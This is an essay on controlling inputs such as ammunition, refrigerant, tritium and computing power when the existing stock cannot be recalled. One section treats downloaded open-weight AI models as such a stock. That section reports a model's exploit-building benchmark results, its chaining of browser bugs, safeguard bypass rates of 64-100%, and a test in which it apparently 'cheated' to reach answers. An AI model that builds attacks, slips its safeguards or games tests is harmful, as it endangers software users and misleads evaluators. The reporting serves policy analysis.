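# Controlling ammunition, refrigerant, spare parts or computing power instead of the stock that needs them

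## What it means to control an input and leave the stock alone

Input control regulates dangerous or harmful goods that are already in many hands. The government restricts an input, which is something the goods need in order to work and their owners have to get from somebody else. It does not try to take back the goods in circulation when the control begins, which are called the legacy stock.

The more obvious remedy is to collect the goods. That works when a seller has a list of buyers and the buyers are willing to hand them over, but often neither is true. The authorities may not know who has the goods, because nobody kept a register or because the goods have changed hands. A government that can ban new sales may be legally barred from seizing goods that people bought lawfully, or may have to pay for them. Owners who want to keep a small object can hide it.

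Removing a stock can be very expensive even when its holders are easy to identify and the equipment is in plain view, like radios on towers. In 2012 a committee of the US House of Representatives warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks. Carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it, according to a 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

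Controlling an input lets a government restrict the use of equipment without having to find it. Guns need cartridges, so a state that cannot find the guns can still regulate who buys ammunition. Cooling equipment loses refrigerant through leaks and repairs, so governments that wanted ozone-destroying refrigerants out of use have cut the supply of new refrigerant and left the installed machines with their owners. Military aircraft need replacement parts for as long as they fly, so a country that sold aircraft to a government that later turned hostile can stop shipping the parts.

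Inputs differ in whether use destroys them. A consumable, such as a cartridge, is used up with each use. A complement, such as a computer chip that runs software, is needed alongside the stock but survives use. Spare parts fall in between because they last through many uses before wearing out. Holders of the stock who expect a restriction, or find a way around it, can stockpile the input.

If an owner has stockpiled *S* units of a consumable and each use takes *c* units, a complete cut-off leaves the owner with *S*/*c* uses. Five hundred cartridges last ten years at 50 shots a year but only ten weeks at 50 a week. The control therefore stops heavy users sooner than light ones, which is a problem if the harm takes only a few shots.

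A durable complement sets no such limit. After sales are cut off, an owner with *K* machines, each good for *r* uses a day, can still get *K* × *r* uses a day until the machines break. Ending sales keeps newcomers out and stops existing owners from expanding, but it doesn't reduce what those owners can already do. Someone who rents a chip by the hour, however, loses access to it when the hour ends. The chip itself is durable, but the user receives it as a consumable, and the company that owns it can end the supply.

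### Downloaded AI models as a legacy stock

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots is physically a very large collection of numbers, called weights, stored in files. Training sets the weights, and running the finished model to produce output is called inference.

During inference, a model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. To write each token, a computer puts the text so far through a long series of multiplications with the model's weights, calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. An answer of a thousand tokens takes roughly a thousand such rounds, which is why companies count and price the use of models in tokens. Inference doesn't wear out the weights, but it occupies a chip and uses electricity. The chip is a durable complement to the model, while electricity is a consumable that is available almost everywhere.

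The amount of computing a model needs varies. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, lowers it at some loss of quality. A model with 100 billion weights shrinks from 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it fits on smaller hardware. Using the model as an agent, which takes a series of actions with software tools, raises the amount of computing needed. An agent might run a program, read the result and decide what to run next. Each result gives the model more tokens to process, and a long task can take hours of inference. An agent also needs something to act on, such as an account, a website or another computer, and those are inputs too.

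Whether any of this amounts to a legacy stock depends on who has the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes closed-weight models, which users can reach only through an interface the developer controls, from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the best-known commercial models are closed, so their makers sell the models' answers but keep the weights.

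*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show what the difference means when something goes wrong. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It also released gpt-oss-120b as open weights, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If that model had turned out to have the same fault, OpenAI could not have reversed the release.

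A copy of a model's weights is complete, so it still works if the maker deletes the original from the download site, and its holder can duplicate it for next to nothing. Requests to a closed model pass through the developer's service, where the developer can check who its customers are, look for misuse and shut accounts, but a copy on someone else's machine need not send any data back, so the maker may not be able to see how it is used. The maker can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it, and a licence restrains only those who mean to honour it.

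Nobody knows how large the stock is, either. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that do not disclose where it came from, and judges the results far harder to trace than equipment. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models tend to be modified and redistributed many times, often in several countries, which makes it hard even for researchers to measure their spread. Two of the obstacles to collecting guns or radios, unknown holders and concealment, are therefore at their worst with models. Models can also be copied, so their stock, unlike that of guns or radios, can grow after the ban without anyone manufacturing anything.

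### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is an example of why governments might want to act on such a stock. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, announced the model on 14 August 2026. The company had trained it to find security flaws in software by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai judged the model so capable that it withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, giving access only to selected security partners. It conceded that it could not control how people used or modified the weights once they were public, and released them on 28 August.

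GLM-5.3 is better at finding security flaws than at turning them into working attacks. A Reuters report by Baptista and Chen gave Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 alongside those for Mythos 5, a model that its American maker, Anthropic, supplies only to vetted organisations. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can review code, find security flaws and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The gap widened with time on a timed set of attack-building tasks. Mythos 5 had finished 181 tasks after two hours and 247 after six, while GLM-5.3 had finished 105 and 130.

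On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had restricted to trusted defenders five months earlier because of its ability to build attacks. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the results. On ExploitBench, where the task was to build a complete exploit for a known bug in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, too small a difference to rank the two. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2, released in June, had scored zero.

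In a test closer to real use, an Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. In another session, Anthropic started a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on a Chrome bug that was already public knowledge. After eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, the model had built a chain of exploits that worked. The computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Any plan to ration computing power has to account for attacks that need so little of it.

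GLM-5.3 refuses some harmful requests, but its safeguards can be bypassed. In Anthropic's report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic gains from this comparison, as Vonk remarks, because it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. But the US government had already reached a similar view of the model's capability. On 17 September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date.

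CAISI also found GLM-5.3 clearly weaker than the best American models, by about four months on a combined measure. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench and 9.4% on ExploitGym, while the best US results were 100% and 44.4%. These scores seem to conflict with Anthropic's near-tie, partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted complete exploits per attempt. The two also used different models for comparison. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced in April, and CAISI compared it with the best available in September. GLM-5.3 appeared in August, so if it roughly equals a model from April, it is about four months behind, which fits CAISI's estimate fairly well.

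Other estimates of the lag are a little longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models and places it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for the previous generation, including GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likened that model, released on 16 June, to one from February. A closed developer that limits a dangerous capability to vetted users therefore delays its spread by months, after which a model with a similar capability permanently joins the stock.

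Two further tests, both from October, help show what GLM-5.3 can do unaided. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated its ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular gave the model 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents, each with several interdependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular cautioned about a separate test of flaw-finding, because code remembered from training had contributed to the answer in roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. Scores on well-known open-source software may therefore overstate what the model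 would find in a program it had never seen.

A stronger open-weight model may already have overtaken GLM-5.3 in general ability. On 27 October the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 46 points on its general index, the best score in the open-weight class, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. In a report on the Chinese site DoNews, 杨 (2026) gives 4 November as Moonshot's deadline for releasing them and puts GLM-5.3 at 32, level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The index covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge but not cyber attack, where GLM-5.3 still has the strongest published record of any open-weight model.

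The amount of harm that has followed is disputed. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than five weeks after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is fair evidence against the most alarmed predictions, but five weeks is a short time, and attackers have no reason to disclose which model they used. Within days of that date, several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions had suffered breaches. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models.

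A commentary in Lawfare concludes that nobody can keep dangerous models away from bad actors. It argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desktop computer, and should put their effort into better security for public and private systems. The argument is hard to fault on possession, since nobody can gather up the copies of GLM-5.3. But running GLM-5.3 takes data-centre hardware, so many people who have the files can't use them on their own computers. Casper and colleagues, though pessimistic about recall, acknowledge that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop serving it. The remaining question is whether a government can leave the copies where they are and withhold something they need, such as the chips, the hosting or the accounts through which an agent acts.

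## When cutting off an input disables what people already own

A government that restricts an input relies on a guess about how owners will respond when the input becomes expensive or hard to find. Economists study that response using the concept of derived demand. Few people want a cartridge or a can of refrigerant for its own sake, so their demand for it comes from their demand for shooting or cold air.

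Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), worked the idea out for house building. If plasterers go on strike, fewer houses go up, each one sells for more, and builders bid against one another for the few plasterers still at work. The most they can offer is the price of a house minus the cost of its other inputs. Marshall gave four conditions under which a shortage drives the price of an input very high. The input must be essential or nearly so, with no good substitute at a moderate price. Buyers must be reluctant to give up the finished product. The input must make up only a small part of the product's cost. Finally, suppliers of the other inputs must be willing to accept much less when business falls off, which leaves more money to pay for the scarce one.

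Equipment that people already own fits the last condition unusually well. The owner has paid for it and may have no other use for it, so they can justify paying almost the whole value of keeping it running for the missing input, up to the cost of a replacement that works without that input.

The condition about cost matters most to a government thinking of a tax. Plasterers' wages were such a small part of the cost of a house, Marshall wrote, that even a 50% rise would reduce demand very little. If wages made up 4% of the cost, for example, the rise would add 2% to it. The economist John Hicks later turned these rules into a formula, which Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, restate. When the other inputs are available in any amount at a steady price,

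*λ* = *σ* + *κ*(*η* − *σ*)

Here *λ* is the percentage by which purchases of the input fall when its price rises by 1%, and *κ* is the input's share of total cost. *η* is the percentage by which sales of the finished product fall when its price rises by 1%. *σ* measures how readily users switch to other inputs, and is zero if they cannot switch.

If *σ* is 0, *η* is 1 and the input makes up 2% of total cost, doubling the input's price reduces its use by only about 2%. A tenfold price rise would raise total cost by 18%.

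Hicks also found that a small share makes demand for an input less responsive, as Marshall's rule holds, only when *η* is larger than *σ*, meaning that buyers give up the product more readily than producers replace the input. If *σ* is 0.5 and *η* is 0.2, *λ* is 0.49 for an input with a 2% share and 0.35 for one with a 50% share, so use of the input with the smaller share falls more. Chirinko and Mallick add that the share itself usually moves with the price, which matters when the price rise is large.

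If users barely respond to price, a tax on an input barely reduces its use. A limit on the input's quantity does reduce use, because less is available, but it also pushes the price up towards Marshall's ceiling. Anyone who can smuggle, hoard or recycle the input can then profit from the high price.

A higher price also deters the wrong people first. A tax on cartridges would reduce target practice well before it reduced murder, because cartridges are a large part of the expense of an afternoon's practice, while their price matters little to a killer who is already risking prison.

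### How long supplies last

Suppose owners have a stockpile of *S* units of a consumable and *N* working machines that each use *c* units a year. Recycling and smuggling bring in another *r* units a year. The stockpile then shrinks by *cN* − *r* every year and lasts

*T* = *S* / (*cN* − *r*)

years. If *r* is at least *cN*, it never runs out.

If a million machines each use two units a year, a stockpile of 10 million units will last five years with no inflow and 20 years with an inflow of 1.5 million units a year. After that, the inflow can keep *r*/*c* of the machines, or 750,000, running indefinitely. Blocking a quarter of the supply the machines need therefore disables a quarter of them, but only after 20 years.

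In practice all of these quantities change, mostly in the owners' favour. Owners build up *S* as soon as they hear a restriction is coming. Once it begins, they use the input more sparingly, which lowers *c*, and the higher price draws in more smuggling and recycling, which raises *r*.

When the complement is durable, such as a computer chip, capacity declines from the start but never runs out completely, whereas users of a consumable can carry on as normal until the stockpile is gone. If surviving units fail at a constant annual rate *d*, the share left after *t* years is e^(−*dt*). At a rate of 10% a year, half are left after about seven years, 37% after ten and 14% after twenty.

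The effect of cutting off an input depends heavily on what the harm consumes. In an invented example, a man has 50 cartridges and uses 5 in each harmful act. Under a complete ban on sales, he could still commit ten such acts, which would take a decade at one a year. To prevent even the first, the government would have to take away at least 46 of his cartridges, or 92%.

If nobody tops it up, a cooler that holds 8 pounds of refrigerant and leaks 10% of it a year will hold 7.2 pounds after one year and about 5.8 after three. If it needs 6 pounds to cool properly, it will fail during the third year, whether or not its owner has done anything harmful. Keeping it full takes 0.8 pounds a year, so a spare 8-pound cylinder would last the owner ten years.

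Refrigerant from scrapped coolers can also keep the others running. One full cooler yields 8 pounds, enough to top up ten others for a year. If owners scrap one cooler in eleven every year and recover all of its refrigerant, the coolers still in use never run short.

### Tritium and the built-in deadline

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear warheads, is a nearly ideal input to cut off because it decays even if nobody uses it. Half of any quantity turns into helium in about 12.3 years, a loss of roughly 5.5% a year.

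*Awash in Tritium* (Cochran, Paine and Norris, 1991) explains how tritium works in a nuclear warhead. A small steel bottle outside the warhead's plutonium or uranium core holds tritium mixed with deuterium, another form of hydrogen. Arming the warhead releases the gas into the core. The nuclear chain reaction heats the gas until the tritium and deuterium fuse, giving off neutrons that greatly speed up the chain reaction. This process, called boosting, takes about 4 grams of tritium in an average warhead. If the amount falls too low, the explosive power drops steeply and the warhead eventually becomes ineffective.

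Armed forces therefore replace the bottles every few years and overfill them to allow for decay. The same researchers calculate that a warhead that needs at least 3 grams must start with 4.4 grams to last 6.7 years, or 5.9 grams to last 12.

Decay also makes tritium hard to hoard, because a larger reserve doesn't last proportionally longer, as it would with cartridges. If an arsenal needs a quantity *Q* of tritium and its owner has *S*, the supply stays sufficient for 12.3 × log₂(*S*/*Q*) years. Twice the required amount is therefore enough for 12.3 years, and each further 12.3 years requires doubling the stock again.

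In 1988 the United States stopped the reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, its only source of tritium, because of safety problems. J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, proposed that the superpowers stop production deliberately. *Groups Urge Nuclear Arms Control By Limiting Production of Materials* (Smith, 1989) reports his argument that tritium's decay would set a "built-in deadline" for negotiated reductions. The Nuclear Control Institute estimated that the two sides would have to retire up to half of their 25,000 warheads. In December 1988 the institute held a workshop on the idea with the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. The academy's summary of *The Tritium Factor* describes a plan to cut both arsenals at the rate tritium decays.

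Even the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Federation of American Scientists, which supported arms control and wanted to end plutonium production, opposed the tritium cut-off because it might not affect American and Soviet weapons equally. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory pointed out that a government could design warheads that used little or no tritium, or secretly make tritium in reactors meant for electricity or ships. *To Be Flexible on Arms, Reactors Must Be Reopened*, a 1989 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, warned that a shortage on the American side alone would amount to unilateral disarmament, that warheads designed to use less tritium would be bigger, and that a shortage could rush negotiators into a bad treaty.

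The hardest objection to answer came from Linton Brooks of the National Security Council staff, who called the cut-off "a technical solution to a political problem". The governments that would run short of tritium also owned the reactors that made it, so the deadline would bind them only as long as they agreed to leave the reactors off.

The expected date of the shortage kept moving later. Some officials had warned that it could come by the summer of 1989 and force the military to cannibalise some warheads for others. By February of that year, the Energy Department thought it could stretch supplies at least to the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Official Calls Tritium Supply Stretchable*. In 1991 Cochran and colleagues calculated that existing tritium would last until 2000, or until 2014 if a further treaty reduced the arsenal to 4,000 warheads. Rowberg (2001), in *The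 Department of Energy's Tritium Production Program*, wrote that the country would need new tritium in 2005 under the treaty limits then in use. After 15 years without making any tritium for weapons, the United States resumed production in September 2003 at Watts Bar, a commercial power station, as the Arms Control Association (2003) reported.

Tritium recycled from retired warheads had filled the gap. Cochran and colleagues estimated that the 23,000 American warheads of 1988, with the supply chain behind them, needed a little under 100 kilograms of tritium and lost more than 5 kilograms a year to decay. Each retired warhead reduced the amount needed and freed its own tritium for the remaining warheads, so retiring about 1,300 in the first year would have covered that year's loss. The researchers expected the arsenal to shrink to about 12,000 by 2000, an average fall of 5.3% a year, which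 is almost exactly the rate at which tritium decays. Mark had hoped that a tritium shortage would force arms reductions. Instead, reductions that governments had chosen for other reasons prevented the shortage.

The Livermore scientists were right that power reactors could supply tritium, although the United States used one openly. Loy (2025) reports in *How Military Tritium Production in Civilian Reactors Can Further Non-proliferation Goals* that France announced a similar plan in 2024 for two reactors at Civaux. Loy argues that moving production to civilian reactors helps arms control, because civilian sites are easier to inspect and governments can close their military reactors.

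Cutting off tritium completely would not have made American warheads harmless, because they could still have produced a nuclear explosion, though a much weaker one. In *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation*, Kalinowski and Colschen (1995) proposed adding tritium to a wider ban on producing weapons material. They concluded that removing all tritium from the American arsenal would greatly reduce its explosive power.

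### When a supplier can police its customers

Tritium has a few producers and one kind of military customer. Most inputs have many customers, nearly all harmless, and a government may want the seller to refuse only the few harmful ones. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) examined when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor mainly benefit from but might be able to prevent. Examples include accountants whose clients commit fraud and employers who hire people with no right to work.

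Kraakman sets four conditions for such liability. First, the misconduct must be serious, and the penalties the state can realistically impose on wrongdoers must fail to deter it. Second, the gatekeeper must not already have enough reason of its own to intervene, since a company that turns away dangerous customers to protect its reputation needs no new law. Third, the gatekeeper must be able and willing to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go. Fourth, legal rules must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

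Reliability is often the hardest of these to achieve. If 19 shops out of 20 check their customers, the people they refuse will look for the twentieth, or send a friend with a clean record. Gilson (1990) considered whether lawyers would want to act as gatekeepers by refusing to bring purely tactical lawsuits, and whether clients would let them. A seller that checks carefully loses business to one that doesn't, so voluntary checks tend to be weakest where customers can easily switch.

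Detection can block many innocent customers, partly because harmful ones are rare. A seller might have 100,000 customers, 100 of whom intend harm, and use a check that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The seller would then refuse 90 harmful customers and 999 innocent ones. Heavy penalties for missing a harmful customer make this worse, because the fine is much larger than the profit on one doubtful sale, so it is safer for the seller to refuse anyone unusual.

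### Six tests for an input control

The economics of derived demand, the arithmetic of depletion and the theory of gatekeepers give six tests of whether controlling an input can disable the stock people already own.

1. Is the input needed? What matters is how much harm the stock can do without it. A warhead without tritium loses much of its power, but its plutonium lasts for thousands of years, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Halting Supply of Nuclear Materials* noted that a government could rebuild it into a weapon designed to work without tritium.

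2. Is it hard to replace? This is *σ* in Hicks's formula, and it usually rises with time. Marshall chose a short strike as his example, and observed that builders could use less plaster or find people outside the trade to do the work tolerably well. An input with no substitute this year may have several in five years, including a homemade version.

3. Is it hard to stockpile or recycle? The answer depends on *S* and *r* compared with yearly use, *cN*. The reserve to measure is the one that owners will have when the restriction takes effect, after any rush to buy. Tritium is very hard to stockpile but easy to recycle, and recycling alone carried the American arsenal for 15 years.

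4. Do few suppliers sell it, and can the government reach them? Both parts matter, because a single large supplier abroad can raise *r* to the level of *cN* and keep every machine running. Tritium had few suppliers, but they were sovereign governments, and nobody could compel them to stop.

5. Does each harmful act consume a lot of it? Dividing a typical owner's reserve by the amount used per act gives the number of acts that a cut-off cannot prevent. If harm takes much less than ordinary use does, a harmful buyer's small purchases are hard to notice among everyone else's. Tritium is unusual because a warhead in storage loses it at the same rate as one on alert.

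6. Can suppliers deny it to harmful users alone? They need a way to recognise those users and a way to stop other customers from buying on their behalf. A government that wants all use to end, including lawful use, can do without this test, provided it is willing to impose the loss on everyone.

Some of the tests matter more than others. Restricting an input achieves little if owners don't need it or can easily replace it, even when there are few suppliers. A large stockpile only delays the effect, while steady recycling or smuggling can cancel it. If each harmful act uses very little of the input, a control may still prevent a long campaign of harm but will seldom prevent the first attack.

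## Ammunition for guns already in private hands

In 1993 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a US senator from New York, argued that the United States had a two-century supply of guns but only about a four-year supply of ammunition. Because guns last for generations but shooters have to keep buying cartridges, he proposed banning some kinds of ammunition or taxing them very heavily. Congress did neither. His four-year estimate also reflected use by the average shooter, who fires mostly at targets, whereas someone planning a single shooting needs only part of one box.

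Congress had already tried and abandoned a milder control. The Gun Control Act of 1968 required ammunition dealers to get a federal licence and record their sales, and barred them from selling to convicted felons. But dealers could not check whether a customer was telling the truth, and cartridges have no serial numbers, so the police could rarely trace one found at a crime scene to a sale. In 1986 Congress repealed the licensing requirement and most of the record-keeping, after the federal firearms bureau agreed that the records were of little use to law enforcement. Selling to a known felon remained a crime, but dealers no longer had to identify their customers.

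### Who was buying

A Los Angeles ordinance required shops to log every ammunition buyer. In *The Criminal Purchase of Firearm Ammunition*, Tita, Braga and colleagues (2006) ran criminal background checks on the buyers logged in April and May 2004. They found that 2.6% of the buyers had a felony conviction or another legal bar to having ammunition. Those buyers bought 10,050 rounds in the two months.

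At that pace, prohibited buyers would have bought about 60,000 rounds a year, in a city that then had about 500 killings a year. A small fraction of those rounds would have been enough for every killing, so a check that stopped nine in ten of the sales could still leave more than enough. The study is better evidence for using checks as a source of leads, because prohibited people were buying openly in ordinary shops and leaving their names, and most people who buy cartridges have a gun.

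How easily a refused customer can buy ammunition elsewhere depends on whom they know. *Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig, Venkatesh and Braga, 2007) examines the illegal market in Chicago, which banned handguns at the time. Illinois also requires a licence to buy guns or ammunition. The paper compares interviews with gang members, thieves, gun dealers, teenagers and others with surveys of arrested people and police data. Guns that cost $50 to $100 in the legal market sold for $250 to $400 on the street. Brokers charged another $30 to $50 to arrange a sale, and 30% to 40% of attempted deals fell through. Ammunition was also scarce, especially for people without gang connections.

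The researchers attribute this to the market being illegal and having few sales. A drug user who buys every few days soon learns who sells, but someone who buys a gun once in several years doesn't, and can't safely ask around. Gangs had better access to weapons, although their leaders often restricted it because shootings attracted police and hurt drug sales. Scarcity therefore affected people acting alone more than organised groups. The study can't separate the effect of the ammunition rules from that of the handgun ban or policing, but it shows that a city can make ammunition hard to find for some people who would misuse it.

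### California's check at the counter

California was the first state to run a background check on every ammunition purchase. Proposition 63, which voters approved in 2016, would have given buyers a four-year permit. The legislature amended it to require a check at each purchase instead, as Bloomberg Law's *Full 9th Cir. to Rehear California Ammo Background Check Suit* (2025) notes. The checks began on 1 July 2019.

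Since January 2018, Californians have had to collect ammunition in person from a licensed vendor. They can order it online, but the seller has to ship it to a vendor. Private individuals trading with each other must also go through a vendor, who may decline to handle the transaction. The vendor may charge up to $5 for an immediate handover and whatever the buyer agrees to for storage. Residents who buy ammunition in another state must have it delivered to a California vendor before taking it home. The exceptions include police officers, licensed dealers, listed collectors and people who got the ammunition from a spouse or close relative.

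In *Rhode v. Bonta*, an appeal ruling on the law, Judge Sandra Ikuta (2025) described four ways to get the state's approval. The fees below include an increase in the price of the standard check from $1 to $5. The California Department of Justice adopted the increase after the programme had run on loans from the state budget.

| Route | Who can use it | State fee | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard check | People whose details match a state firearm record | $5 | Usually under a minute; approval lasts 18 hours |
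| Basic check | Anyone the law allows to have ammunition | $19 | Five to six days on average; approval lasts 30 days and covers one purchase |
| Certificate of eligibility | People who pass a fingerprint and criminal-record check | $22 a year, plus $5 per purchase | Approval lasts 18 hours |
| Purchase together with a gun | People the state has approved to buy that gun | $31.19, the ordinary fee for the gun check | Ten-day wait |

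Nearly everyone uses the standard check. The department expects about 1.04 million of them a year and only 5,506 basic checks.

In a basic check, the vendor swipes the customer's identity card and the system searches four state databases, which cover criminal history, mental-health prohibitions, restraining orders and wanted persons. If the name appears in any of them, an analyst reviews the entry by hand. A standard check looks for the customer in the state's records of gun owners, and then in a file of owners who have since lost the right to have guns. It is quick because the state vetted these people when they bought their guns. But it fails if the customer's name, date of birth, identity number or address differs from the record, as happens when an owner has moved without telling the state.

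None of the routes limits how much a person can buy. A $5 fee adds ten cents a round to a box of 50 but only half a cent a round to a case of 1,000, which gives owners a reason to buy rarely and in bulk. California's law is meant to deny ammunition only to harmful users, which is the last of the six tests, and it does nothing to shrink the stockpiles of people who pass its checks. Someone who buys a case this year and is convicted of a felony next year may still have most of it.

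### Prohibited buyers and wrong addresses

California's background checks blocked more than 100 felons and other prohibited people from buying ammunition in the first month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California ammo background check law blocked 100-plus sales last month* (2019). Over the first seven months, the standard check identified 188 people as prohibited. It also produced 101,047 rejections because the customer's details matched no record, which is about 16% of all standard checks and about 537 rejections for every prohibited person identified. Across all types of check, the state refused 770 purchases because it had identified the customer as prohibited. It reviewed most of these refusals and found that 16 involved eligible customers.

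The mismatch rate later fell but remained high. Ikuta relied on the trial judge's finding that problems with the system blocked eligible Californians at least 11% of the time. On a million checks a year, that would be more than 100,000 failed purchases. A rejected customer can correct the record or pay $19 for a basic check, but many seem to do neither. The US Department of Justice's *En Banc Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, which supports the gun owners, notes that more than a third of those rejected in January 2022 had still not bought ammunition six months later.

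The figure of 188 probably understates how many prohibited people the check stopped. A felon who got his gun illegally has no entry in the state's records, so the standard check rejects him as a mismatch without looking at his criminal history. He is unlikely to pay $19 for a more thorough check. If prohibited people had made up 2.6% of California's buyers in 2019, as they did in Los Angeles in 2004, thousands of them would have tried to buy ammunition. Some presumably stayed away once they heard about the checks, and an unknown number of others are among the 101,047.

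The law's most concrete achievement is helping the state find illegally held guns. California keeps a list of people who bought guns legally, later lost the right to own them and didn't give them up. In 2022, 194 people on the list tried to buy ammunition and failed the check. Agents from the California Department of Justice investigated them and seized 56 guns and 6,621 rounds. The number of guns is small, but each belonged to someone already barred from having it. The ammunition checks thus led the authorities to some of the guns themselves, which input control doesn't have to do to work in theory.

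It is much harder to establish whether the law has prevented shootings. The checks began eight months before the pandemic, which brought a rush to buy guns and a sharp rise in killings across the country, so comparing the years before and after provides weak evidence by itself. Evidence from the same period about scarcity in general is discouraging. American shops ran short of ammunition in 2020 and prices jumped, yet the national rate of gun killings rose by about a third that year. The shortage didn't prevent that rise, though ammunition may have had no part in it.

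Opponents of a national system object that it would have to handle 150 to 250 million checks a year, several times the load of the federal system that checks gun buyers. California's experience suggests a lower number. If all Americans bought ammunition as often per head as Californians do, there would be about 9 million checks a year, and if people in the other states bought five times as often as Californians, there would be about 40 million. That load would still be heavy, but errors look like a more serious obstacle than volume, because an 11% error rate across 40 million checks would block more than 4 million purchases.

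### Rhode v. Bonta

Kim Rhode, an Olympic shooting medallist, sued in 2018 with six other Californians, three out-of-state ammunition sellers and a gun owners' association. The trial judge, Roger Benitez, blocked the law in 2020. An appeal court set that order aside in 2022 so he could reconsider the case under a new Supreme Court decision, *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*. Under *Bruen*, a court first asks whether the text of the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, covers what the person wants to do. If it does, the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns.

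Benitez struck the law down again in January 2024, this time permanently. Within days a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let California keep running the checks during its appeal. JURIST's *US appeals court overrules decision blocking California ammunition background check law* (2024) gives the vote as 2 to 1.

In July 2025 another panel ruled for the gun owners, also by 2 to 1. Ikuta reasoned that a gun doesn't work without ammunition, so a right to keep working guns has to include a right to get ammunition. California conceded this. The more a stock depends on an input, the better restricting the input works, but the more likely a court is to see it as a restriction on the stock itself.

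The judges disagreed about whether the checks burden the right enough to matter. Ikuta held that they do, because they apply to every purchase, cost money each time and set no deadline for the state to answer. She added that the fee, then $1, was available only to people who had already paid $31.19 to register a gun or $22 for a certificate. Judge Jay Bybee, dissenting, replied that the great majority of checks cost a dollar and take less than a minute. The same court had upheld a zoning rule that made people travel further to reach a gun shop, and he thought a one-minute check was a smaller obstacle than a longer drive.

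California then had to find historical precedents, and it offered colonial and nineteenth-century gunpowder licences, permits to carry concealed weapons, and laws that made dangerous people post a bond. Ikuta rejected them all. The gunpowder laws regulated sellers and mostly aimed to prevent fires, the carry permits required a single check, and judges demanded bonds only from people they had reason to fear. No early American government had checked every buyer of ammunition, but none had the means to do so in under a minute.

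A footnote in *Bruen* may decide the case. It says that nothing in the decision casts doubt on "shall-issue" licences, which a state must grant to anyone who meets objective conditions, unless the state abuses them through long waits or exorbitant fees. Ikuta thought California's system too different for the footnote to protect it, because those licences generally last for years and an ammunition approval can expire in 18 hours. Bybee complained that this punishes the state for making its checks quicker. The four-year permit in the original Proposition 63 would have been much more like the licences the Supreme Court had in mind.

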